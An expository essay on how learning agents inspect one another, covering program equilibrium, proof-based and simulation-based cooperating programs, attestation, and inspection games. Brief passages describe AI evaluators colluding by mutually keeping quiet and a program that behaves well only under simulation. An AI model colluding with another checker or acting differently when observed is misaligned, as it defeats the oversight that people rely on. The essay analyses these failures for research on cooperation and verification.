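# Recursive Inspection Among Learning Agents and the Problem of Trust

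## What it means for learning agents to inspect one another

In recursive inspection, an agent that inspects another can itself be inspected, either by that agent or by a third. The subject has no established literature of its own, but relevant results come from game theory, logic, economics and machine learning. The research area closest to all of them is Cooperative AI, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed as the study of how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare.

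In a hypothetical case, two firms buy from the same forty suppliers, and each has a purchasing agent, a program that chooses and orders for it. The agents can agree to vet twenty suppliers each and exchange reports at the same moment. Vetting uses 1 unit of the agent's firm's budget, and an honest report is worth 2 units to the firm that receives it. Either agent can skip the work and send a made-up report. The two firms will not deal with each other again.

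Before the deal, each agent may read the other's program. Agent A opens B's program and finds, in effect, a single instruction to read A's program and do the vetting if A is going to do it. This does not tell A what B will do, because B's action depends on A's program, which in turn instructs A to read B's program and act on the result. A could run a copy of B and watch, but the copy would start by running a copy of A, which would run a copy of B, and so on. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described how two programs that each try to simulate the other compute indefinitely, so a contest between them needs a time limit. Reasoning about the other program instead of running it does not obviously help. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies agents that search for a proof of what the other will do before they act,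 and there too each agent's decision seems to depend on a conclusion about the other's.

### Agents that learn

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome (here, the firm's gain from the deal), and the learning procedure then makes actions that brought high rewards more likely. In many current systems a neural network represents the policy, and learning changes the network's parameters, a very long list of numbers.

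A learning agent can change after it has been inspected, so A may read B's parameters on Monday and deal with a different B on Friday. Inspection also changes what earns a learner reward. Suppose A's policy contains a rule to fake the report whenever the other agent is too simple to read programs. B can read programs, so the rule would never apply to B, but B may still turn A down on finding it. In this situation, called policy dependence, A's reward depends on its whole policy as others read it, not only on the actions it takes.

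### Ways of inspecting and shapes of recursion

An agent can inspect another by reading its code or parameters, by running a copy of it, or by checking its work. Reading could reveal the most, because a program's text determines what it would do even in situations that never come up. But this is hard with a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about the output of such a program. Running a copy requires no understanding of its internals, but the inspector learns only how it behaves in the situations tried. Checking work requires no access to the program. If agent B sends agent A a report on suppliers, A can vet a few of them again to find out whether those entries were honest, but by then the deal is done.

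Many inspectors will see only part of what they would like to see, and this partial transparency is probably the normal condition. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a deployed model may answer queries without exposing its parameters, and that two agents may know little more about each other than that they come from the same company.

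Here, trusting an agent means relying on it while checking it less than one could. If agent B reports on twenty suppliers, a firm that re-vets two of them before accepting the report trusts B more than a firm that re-vets all twenty, whatever anyone at either firm feels about B. This trust saves money when B is honest and loses it when B is not, so it needs a justification. One possible justification is commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. The paper suggests that AI agents could themselves serve as commitment devices, and adds that whatever makes a promise credible can also make a threat credible.

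Recursive inspection can form a circle or a chain. In a circle, A and B inspect each other, as the purchasing agents do. Everyone is examined, but neither agent's behaviour is settled before the other's. In a chain, C inspects A, who inspects B. For example, A's firm might employ an auditor, C, to check how carefully A reviewed B's report. This avoids the regress because the chain ends with C, but nobody examines C. The two can also mix, as when B can find out how strict C is. B's honesty will then depend on C as well as on A.

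Operations researchers already use the term "recursive inspection game" in a different sense. In von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016), an inspector spreads a limited number of visits across time periods. The recursion runs over those periods, and no one inspects the inspector.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma when nobody can look

The purchasing deal is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits puzzles of this structure to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on them for the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the name and the prison story to Albert Tucker. Each of the two players either cooperates (vets) or defects (fakes the report). A player receives T for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited, with T > R > P > S. In the purchasing case T is 3, R is 2, P is 1 and S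 is 0, as in Howard's paper. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B vets | B fakes |
|---|---|---|
| **A vets** | R, R (2, 2) | S, T (0, 3) |
| **A fakes** | T, S (3, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

Suppose neither agent can inspect the other. If B vets, A gets 3 by faking and 2 by vetting. If B fakes, A gets 1 by faking and 0 by vetting. Faking is better for A in both cases, or in game theory terms, defection dominates cooperation, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do. The same holds for B, so both fake and get 1, when both could have gotten 2 by vetting.

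That outcome is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual vetting is not an equilibrium, since either agent gains a unit by switching to a fake. Promises exchanged beforehand do not change the payoffs, because breaking one carries no penalty. Howard notes that playing the game a fixed number of times does not help either, because every equilibrium still consists of defection in every round. Cooperation can become an equilibrium when the number of rounds is uncertain, but this requires later rounds in which players can respond to past conduct, and the purchasing agents meet only once.

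### Program equilibrium and CliqueBot

If the firms choose programs instead of actions, each program takes the other's text as input and returns an action, vet or fake. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, took the idea from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz had in mind software such as the proxies that bid for users on eBay, and illustrated the dilemma with two programmers who must each decide whether to open private disk space to the public.

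A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only its own program. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions. In a two-player game, U₁(p₁, p₂) is player 1's payoff when the players submit programs p₁ and p₂. The pair is a program equilibrium if U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) for every program q that player 1 could submit instead, and the matching condition holds for player 2.

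The simplest cooperative example is now usually called CliqueBot. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both firms submit CliqueBot, both agents vet and each firm gets R. If A's firm submits any other program, B's CliqueBot defects and A's firm gets at most P, which is less than R. So neither firm has a reason to switch.

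Although the payoffs have not changed, the dominance argument no longer applies once B reads A's program. The argument compares A's two actions while holding B's action fixed, but when A's firm changes A's program, it now also changes what B does.

To recognise itself, a program that stored a complete copy of its own text would have to be longer than itself. Howard solved this problem with a trick from mathematical logic. The program stores only its first half, as quoted data. It checks that the other program's first half matches the stored text, and then that the other program's second half is the same text in quotation marks. Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC and named the strategy MIRROR. Tennenholtz avoided the problem by using a language in which a program can refer to both submitted files directly. In Howard's imaginary tournament, five MIRROR programs and five programs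 that always defect each play every other program once. A defector scores 9 points, 1 from each game. A MIRROR program scores 13, with 2 from each of its four twins and 1 from each of the five defectors.

Several people found the idea separately. R. P. McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 article, which Howard discovered only as the 1988 paper was going to print. Howard credits the economist K. G. Binmore with suggesting the study of players who can see each other's type, as if each wore a number encoding its program on its forehead. Ariel Rubinstein treated the subject in a 1998 book, and Tennenholtz gave it its present name and proved a general theorem: a longer program of the same kind can sustain any payoffs achievable in the game that give each player at least as much as the others could hold it to. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that all four works contain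 the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program has since been given other names, including "Cooperate with Copies" in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

Exact copying is too brittle a basis for trust. Howard saw that inserting a few extra spaces in one line, and adjusting the stored text to match, creates a new type of program that recognises its own copies and defects against the original. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), agents that depend on program equality will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, however alike their reasoning. Exact matching is even less reliable for learning agents, because two networks that train separately will almost never match number for number, and a single learning step would break a match that did exist.

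The test also checks a program's identity and not its conduct, so CliqueBot defects even against a program that would have cooperated with everybody. Two rival firms would have to agree on the exact text in advance, which takes considerable coordination between parties who already had trouble coordinating. Howard proposed a partial repair, in which programs compare only the subroutine that handles the dilemma and may differ everywhere else. That helps with hand-written code, but a neural network seldom has a separate subroutine to compare. Programs that use proof or simulation to establish what the other will do, and cooperate on that basis, are more promising.

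### Whether the code on show is the code that runs

All of this assumes that the code A reads is the program that will act for B. A could check this through remote attestation, in which a protected area of the processor in B's machine computes a fingerprint of the program as it loads and signs it with a key the machine's owner cannot access. A then compares this fingerprint with that of the code it was shown. The assumption is still hard to guarantee in practice because the party being checked often controls the machine, and because much of what determines an agent's behaviour can lie outside the part that the hardware measures.

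Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system to prove that an AI agent's answers had passed through a published safety filter. It caught every forgery they simulated, including all ten in which the developer altered a line of the filter's code, and it slowed the agent by about a third. But the fingerprint covered only the filter and the program around it. The agent stayed secret, and its language model ran on an outside service. A proof about a code file does not solve this problem either, because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, it does not assure anyone that the agent they are dealing with is running that file.

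The hardware also has weaknesses. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected memory using a device placed between the memory modules and their slots. An owner who obtained the signing key this way could vouch for a program that was not running. Intel (2025) regards such physical attacks as outside the scope of its protection, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) judges it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. The theory mostly takes for granted that the program inspected is the one running, though Critch and colleagues say explicitly that their results hold where each side has full visibility into the other's true operating procedures.

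### What the evidence has to settle

Mutual inspection by CliqueBots always reaches a definite result, because comparing two files takes a moment and involves no prediction. Inspection may never reach one when two agents each wait to learn what the other will do, as in the opening case, or when everyone in a larger group tries to predict everyone else.

The result may not justify trust. Two agents may settle quickly on mutual defection, or A may settle on cooperation after seeing only the part of B that B's owner chose to show. Cooperation may also be bad for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI agents whose job is to challenge or evaluate one another. When each is tempted to report the other, mutual cooperation means that both keep quiet. This collusion benefits the agents but makes the check fail.

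A learner may not find the policies that make use of inspection. A person who understood the argument wrote CliqueBot, but a reinforcement learner has to find something like it by trial and error. It could instead arrive at mutual defection, since two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium. Learning methods that work for one agent also don't necessarily work for several. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, reliably finds the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions, but Hammond and colleagues note that it can cycle without settling when there are several agents whose interests partly conflict. Research on learning is also the newest part of the subject. As late as 2022, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* identified only one published machine-learning study of program equilibrium, by Hutter in 2020.

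## Proofs about fixed programs that inspect each other

When two programs each wait to find out what the other will do, there are two known ways to end the wait, provided neither program is still learning. An agent can search for a proof of the other's action and give up after a fixed amount of work. Or it can run a copy of the other but occasionally act without running anything, which ends the chain of simulations. Either method lets the two purchasing agents vet each other in a one-off deal. Unlike CliqueBot, neither method requires their programs to match.

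### Cooperating only on proof

DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", takes the other agent's source code and looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other agent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a version with no limit on proof length, which they called FairBot. Critch and colleagues studied the limited version, which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot.

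A proof here is a text that follows the rules of a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Every program and every proof has a code number, so arithmetic can express a claim about what a program does as a claim about numbers. A program can check mechanically whether a text is a valid proof. DupocBot can therefore check every string of up to k symbols in alphabetical order, and it always finishes because there are finitely many.

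DupocBot's behavior depends on the size of its proof budget, k. Critch and colleagues ask how many characters it takes to prove that an agent which always defects will defect. Ten are too few to write the proof down, while a billion, about 200,000 pages, are more than enough. If k is very small, DupocBot defects against everyone, even CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it never completes a proof.

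No opponent can exploit DupocBot, whatever the limit k on its proof search. The argument assumes only that the formal system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. This holds even for opponents written to confuse it, because it defects when a program is too tangled for it to find a proof. DupocBot also defects against some honest agents, because a search of k symbols cannot confirm that they cooperate.

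If two agents both run DupocBot and cooperate, they are in a program equilibrium, because an agent that switches to a program that defects gets a payoff of at most 1.

### Why two copies cooperate

Two DupocBots do cooperate, but this is far from obvious, because each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and about 95% expected both searches to end without a proof and both programs to defect. They pictured a proof that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, which would never fit into k symbols.

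For large enough k, the two programs cooperate because of a theorem the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement C, if a formal system can prove □C → C ("if C has a proof, then C is true"), then it can prove C. Raymond Smullyan illustrated this with a cure that works only if the patient believes in it, and used the theorem to argue that such a cure must work.

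Let C be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself". The code implies that □C → C, because if C has a proof and k is large enough, each copy finds the proof and cooperates, which makes C true. Löb's theorem then gives C without assuming that C has a proof.

1. Build a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then C". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves, related to the trick that let Howard's program contain its own text.
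2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Then "if Ψ has a proof, then C" has one too, because it is equivalent to Ψ.
3. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Combining this with the previous step gives a proof of C.
4. If C has a proof, both copies find it and cooperate, so C is true.
5. The argument has now shown, without assuming that Ψ has a proof, that *if* Ψ has a proof, then C. But that is Ψ. So Ψ has been proved after all, and C follows.

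The proof is one finite text that refers to itself, so it avoids an infinite regress of proofs about proofs, and both copies can find it.

A matching argument that the copies defect fails because DupocBot acts only on proofs of cooperation. A proof that both copies will defect would not cause either of them to defect, so the prediction of defection, unlike that of cooperation, is not self-fulfilling.

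The two programs need not be copies. Barasz and colleagues give a version of the proof for two separately written FairBots. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The code of the second gives □A → B, and the code of the first gives □B → A. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B, which make both programs cooperate, so "A and B" is true whenever it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, it is true. The two programs can be in different programming languages and can even use different formal systems, as long as both systems can carry out this argument.

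### Fitting the proof into a budget

Löb's original theorem places no limit on the length of a proof, so it does not settle what a program with a finite k will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* therefore relies on a bounded version, whose full proof is in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, by Andrew Critch. Write □ₙp for "p has a proof of at most n symbols", and let p[k] be a statement that depends on k. Suppose the system can prove that, for all large k,

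□_f(k) p[k] → p[k],

where f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k. Then there is a threshold above which the system proves p[k] for every k. Taking f(k) = k and letting p[k] be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself" gives the result for the two agents.

The logarithm appears because Löb's argument has the same steps for every k, and the only part that grows is the number k, which takes about log k digits to write. A budget of a billion symbols takes only about thirty binary digits to write. The third step could break the argument, because there the system writes out a check of one of its own proofs, and the check is longer than the proof. Critch and colleagues assume that it is longer by at most a constant factor. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that this is enough because the argument only involves checking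 proofs that are very short compared with k.

The same 2016 paper by Critch extends the result from copies to a large class of programs. Each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and its budget includes an allowance that grows with the length of the other's code. Any two such programs cooperate once both budgets are large enough, even if their code and budgets differ.

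None of this gives the threshold, and trying strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If both programs happen to try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Finding a proof therefore takes much longer than checking one, which suggests that in practice an agent would hand over a proof of its own good conduct for the other to check. Critch and colleagues also give a probabilistic version of the program, which looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. Two such programs both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or 90% when q is 0.95, so the result tolerates some randomness in the agents' actions.

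### Giving the benefit of the doubt

CupodBot(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", has the opposite default. It defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect against it, so by soundness it never exploits anyone. For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks like the more generous program. Löb's argument applies with the two actions exchanged. A proof that they will defect makes them defect, so such a proof exists, and they find it.

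Under full inspection, agents that cooperate only because they lack evidence against each other therefore do worse than agents that wait for evidence in each other's favour. Critch and colleagues suggest that an institution about to reveal its inner workings should first switch from a rule like CupodBot's to one like DupocBot's.

They could not determine what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Symmetry should have helped, since each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, but both use the same proof checker, which does not treat the two words alike.

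Duclaux and colleagues settled the question by building a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. It adds two constants to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the constants throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so a proof search and the same search with the constants swapped either both succeed or both fail. Swapping the actions inside both programs therefore swaps the actions they take.

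Suppose DupocBot plays *a* and CupodBot plays *b* against each other. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in both programs turns each program into the other and reverses the action played in each seat. The CupodBot now in DupocBot's seat therefore plays the opposite of *a*. But this is the original match with the seats reversed, where CupodBot plays *b*, so *b* is the opposite of *a* and exactly one program cooperates. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k.

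Duclaux and colleagues also wrote the whole theory in Lean, a language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. To rely on the results, a reader only has to read ten definitions, because the kernel checks the rest. People do make mistakes when they reason about such programs by hand. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other defects", and left it as an easy exercise to show that the program cooperates with CooperateBot. But for large k it defects against everybody. A proof that it will defect makes "I cooperate" false and the whole conditional therefore true, so the program defects, which is another self-fulfilling prediction.

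### The cost of proving that a search failed

When DupocBot plays CupodBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, but neither program finds a proof within k symbols of what the other will do. Each acts as it does only because its own search for a proof fails. To predict what CupodBot will do, DupocBot would therefore have to prove within k symbols that another search of k symbols fails.

Duclaux and colleagues show that when a program's search for a proof of at most k symbols fails, there is not always a proof of at most k symbols that the program then takes its default action. Their example, AntiBot, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects, which is its default action. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So the search fails and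 AntiBot defects, but there is no proof of at most k symbols that it defects.

It is an open question how much longer such a proof must be in general. One can always prove that a search failed by listing every string of up to k symbols and checking that none is the proof in question, but that list is exponentially long. The shortcut is to prove that the system contains no contradiction within k symbols. Suppose DupocBot faces a constant defector. It is easy to prove that this opponent defects, so a proof that it cooperates would produce a contradiction. If there are no short contradictions, DupocBot's search must therefore fail. A proof that there are no contradictions up to length n must be at least as long as some fixed power of n. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it is unknown whether about n symbols would be enough.

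This affects PrudentBot, an attempt by Barasz and colleagues to repair DupocBot's main weakness, which is that it cooperates with CooperateBot when it could gain a unit by defecting. They regard that as a mistake and compare CooperateBot to a cold virus. A virus that never mutates into something worse is in a sense cooperating with its host, but nobody feels obliged to spread it in return. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, while FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both.

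An agent that provably cooperates with FairBot cannot defect against CooperateBot unless it considers how its opponent treats a third party. Suppose the agent considers only what it can prove about the opponent's conduct towards itself. FairBot provably cooperates because the agent provably cooperates with FairBot, and CooperateBot provably cooperates because it cooperates with everyone. The agent therefore cannot distinguish the careful cooperator from the indiscriminate one, and must treat them the same.

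The second test requires a proof that a search failed, since FairBot defects against a constant defector only because it finds no proof of the defector's cooperation. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot run the second test in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. When every search has a budget, the stronger system no longer solves the problem, and PrudentBot needs enough room to write the proof down. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded PrudentBot that uses the same k for both tests and worked out what it does under each answer to the open question. If a k-symbol search's failure cannot be proved in k symbols, two PrudentBots defect against each other, as do PrudentBot and DupocBot. If it can, both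 pairs cooperate.

This limits how well an agent can check another agent that is itself a checker. Suppose B wants to know whether the auditor C will accept honest work and reject dishonest work. If C accepts work only on proof, as DupocBot does, then it accepts when its search for a proof succeeds, and the proof it finds is itself evidence that C will find it. C rejects when that search fails. Confirming that C would catch a cheat may therefore take B more computation than C's entire budget, even when confirming that C would accept honest work takes little. For an auditor that accepts work unless it finds a fault, approval takes more computation to predict than rejection.

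A designer can get around this in a chain of inspectors by giving each one a larger budget than the one it inspects. That is impossible in a circle, because A and B cannot each have a larger budget than the other.

### Simulation with a small chance of not looking

Running a copy of the other agent requires no proofs, but the chain of copies has to end. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, gave a solution now called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, called the grounding probability, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program on its own code and does whatever the other program does in that run.

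Suppose two of these programs meet. The first acts without looking with probability ε. With probability 1 − ε it runs a copy of the second, which again acts without looking with probability ε and otherwise runs a copy of the first. The chance that the chain contains exactly n simulations is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ε,

because the program must look n times in a row and then not look. The probability of never stopping is zero. The expected number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, and counting the original program as well, an average of 1/ε programs run.

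With ε = 0.1, the first program acts without running a simulation 10% of the time, starts a chain of exactly one simulation 9% of the time, and starts a chain of exactly two 8.1% of the time. On average ten programs run, including the original, but more than 44 run about 1% of the time. However long the chain, the last program cooperates without running a simulation. The program simulating it copies that action, and so on back to the original, so both agents cooperate every time and each firm gets 2.

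Against a constant defector, the program cooperates only when it does not look, which is 10% of the time. Its firm gets 0 in those cases and 1 in the other 90%, for an average of 0.9. The defector's firm averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 it would get against a DupocBot but well below the 2 it would get by cooperating. Raising ε makes the program faster but also easier to exploit.

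| Grounding probability ε | Average number of programs run when two copies meet | Payoff against a constant defector | The defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

At ε = 0.5 a defector does as well as a cooperator, and above that, cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The same limit applies to programs that cooperate only some of the time. If a program cooperates with probability p, its opponent cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and with these payoffs the program earns 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε). When ε is below 0.5, this rises with p, so the best reply is to always cooperate.

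The calculation assumes that the other program behaves in a simulation as it would in the real interaction. A program that could recognise a simulation would cooperate there and defect afterwards. In the theory, a program cannot recognise a simulation because the simulated copy and the real one receive the same input. In practice, the simulator has to reproduce the real situation closely enough that the program cannot detect the difference.

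Oesterheld compares the program with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The simulated run takes the place of the last round, so the approach works even though the two firms meet only once. The program has reason to cooperate because there may be another observer, much as a player in a repeated game does because there may be another round. Oesterheld showed that many other strategies for repeated two-player games can be turned into programs in the same way. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, so two firms would not have to agree in advance on which method to use.

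### What simulation can sustain

Cooper and colleagues examined the limits of Oesterheld's program, which looks at one simulated action of one opponent. With three agents, each program has two others to simulate. It does so with probability 1 − ε, so each run leads on average to 2 − 2ε new ones. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, and the number of simulations tends to grow instead of dying out. Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, keeps the number down but loses information. In one of their examples, the second and third players can defect, and the first can fine either of them. If the first player simulates the second and sees it defect, the second may be a cheat, or it may have simulated the third and be punishing a defection it saw there, so the first player cannot tell which of them to fine.

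Cooper and colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program starts by counting how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If T is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs every program on the same list with some of the first numbers removed, which puts the copies in earlier rounds. It then chooses its action based on what every program did in all those rounds. The process ends because every copy is in an earlier round than the program that runs it. Every program can also identify which defected first.

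Many of the simulations are duplicates. If each program runs them all from scratch, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the process always ends. If the programs store and reuse results, and their decision rules are quick to compute, the expected time grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

With shared random numbers and a small enough ε, simulation can sustain almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-match programs can. The exceptions are outcomes in which some player gets no more than the others could limit it to. Without shared random numbers, simulation can sustain fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show why with an example of three pirates splitting 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who steals more than a fair share gets 14 if the others do nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a split of 9 each, but a lawyer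 hired by only one pirate cannot stop a thief.

Suppose the first pirate's program decides at random to run off three quarters of the time. Each of the other two simulates it using separate random numbers, so each sees a theft three quarters of the time, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. Both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate then gets 9. The rest of the time, the first pirate gets 14 when running off and 10 when not, which averages 13. The first pirate's overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the other two respond by running off as well, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Punishment requires both inspectors to act together, but their separate simulations do not always show a theft at the same time.

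This problem does not arise when each agent's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. In the purchasing deal, for example, vetting always lowers the payoff of the agent's own firm by 1 and raises the other firm's by 2. For games of this kind, Cooper and colleagues recover the full range without shared random numbers, for any number of players. They also prove that no program that works only by simulation can do this for games in general.

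Looking back over several rounds also helps with two players, because how often an agent does something cannot be judged from a single observation. In one of their examples, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second, who then receives $6 and returns either $2 or $4. The new programs can sustain an arrangement in which the first player sends the money and the second returns $4 about half the time. Oesterheld's program cannot, because it looks at the second player only once and so can't tell whether that player is keeping to the agreed rate.

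In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, agents watch one simulation together before they act, instead of privately running copies of one another. The simulation shows their current situation, including simulated agents who are watching a simulation of their own, and at each level there is a small chance that no further simulation runs. The paper proves that, for any number of players, this is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly with a discount on later rounds. Everything known about repeated games therefore carries over, including the existence of equilibria that are worse for everyone than a single round would be, because agents can also threaten each other into bad outcomes. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer expect simulation to help in practice, because every player would have to agree to use it and would refuse if it expected to lose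 by it.

### Whether anyone would arrive at such programs

These theorems show that some programs can inspect each other, reach a decision and deserve the trust they place in each other. The theorems take these programs as given. Barasz and colleagues claim only that their kind of cooperation is possible, and they call the setting artificial, mainly because the agents exchange source code with perfect reliability. Critch and colleagues leave open the question of under what conditions a population containing some DupocBots would evolve towards cooperation that others can verify.

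Trial and error may not find DupocBot. Suppose two learners both have its structure and adjust only the budget k. If k is too small for Löb's argument to fit, both defect and earn 1, as they would without searching. Raising k slightly within this range doesn't change the reward, or lowers it if computation is penalized. A learner that faces a finished DupocBot is hardly better off. Its reward stays at or below 1 until DupocBot can prove that it cooperates, then jumps to 2, so a policy that cooperates 99% of the time earns no more than one that never cooperates.

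ε-grounded FairBot is more forgiving to learn against. With ε = 0.1, the formula for a partner's payoff becomes 1.2 + 0.8p, so every ten-point rise in how often the learner cooperates adds 0.08 to its expected reward. But this slope appears only when the learner compares whole policies. Within a single deal, once the other agent has run its simulation and made its choice, cooperating still costs the learner 1.

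## Economic models of costly checking and of checking the checker

The programs in the proofs above are written to inspect each other, at little or no cost. Economists usually start with an inspector who must pay for each inspection and can choose not to inspect. Such an inspector may choose to learn nothing even when full information is available, and the party being inspected can anticipate this.

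### The inspection game

The standard model is the inspection game, which Melvin Dresher studied in 1962 as a problem in arms control. Researchers have since applied it to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution. Suppose a firm buys a supplier report from agent B, and the firm's own agent, A, can re-vet the suppliers before the firm relies on the report. B can comply by vetting honestly, or violate by faking. B gets 0 for complying, gains g from a fake that A misses, and loses f from a fake that A catches. A loses c by inspecting and L from an undetected fake. The table uses g = 2, f = 8, c = 1 and L = 10, and lists A's payoff first.

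| | B complies | B fakes |
|---|---|---|
| **A inspects** | −c, 0 (−1, 0) | −c, −f (−1, −8) |
| **A does not inspect** | 0, 0 (0, 0) | −L, g (−10, 2) |

No pair of definite choices is stable here. If A always inspects, B complies, and A wastes a unit each time. If A stops inspecting, B starts faking, and A should inspect again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning each agent picks its action at random with a fixed probability. Each probability has to leave the *other* agent indifferent between its two actions, because an agent that preferred one would always take it.

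Let p be the probability that A inspects. B expects (1 − p)g − pf from faking and 0 from complying, and these are equal when

p = g/(g + f).

Let q be the probability that B fakes. A pays c by inspecting and expects to lose qL by not inspecting, and these are equal when

q = c/L.

With the numbers above, A inspects 20% of the time and B fakes 10% of the time.

B's payoffs determine how often A inspects, and A's payoffs determine how often B fakes. A larger fine therefore does not change how often B fakes. If f rises from 8 to 18, A needs to inspect only 10% of the time to keep B indifferent, and B still fakes 10% of the time. Undetected fakes rise from 8% of reports to 9%. Lowering the cost of inspection does reduce faking. If c falls to 0.5, B fakes 5% of the time, although A inspects no more often than before.

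The result about fines depends on A being free to skip an inspection. Von Stengel, following earlier work by Michael Maschler, also considers an inspector who can publicly commit to an inspection rate, for example by spinning a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. If A commits to inspecting 20% of the time, or slightly more, B gains nothing by faking and so complies. A's expected cost falls from 1 to 0.2. A larger fine now helps, because with f = 18 A can commit to a rate of 10%, which lowers its expected cost to 0.1.

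### Why the inspector needs checking too

Once B complies every time, A's inspections never find anything but still cost 1 each. A would do better to skip inspecting the wheel and report that all is well. If B realises this, B goes back to faking, so somebody has to check that A really inspects. A second inspector, C, could do it, but C faces the same problem, because C has no reason to pay for checking A unless A sometimes skips an inspection.

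Hurwicz (2007) took up this regress in his Nobel lecture on mechanism design, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired outcome. The lecture's title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it pointless to put a wife under guard because the guards could not be trusted either. Plato was more hopeful, and in the *Republic* he has Glaucon say that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

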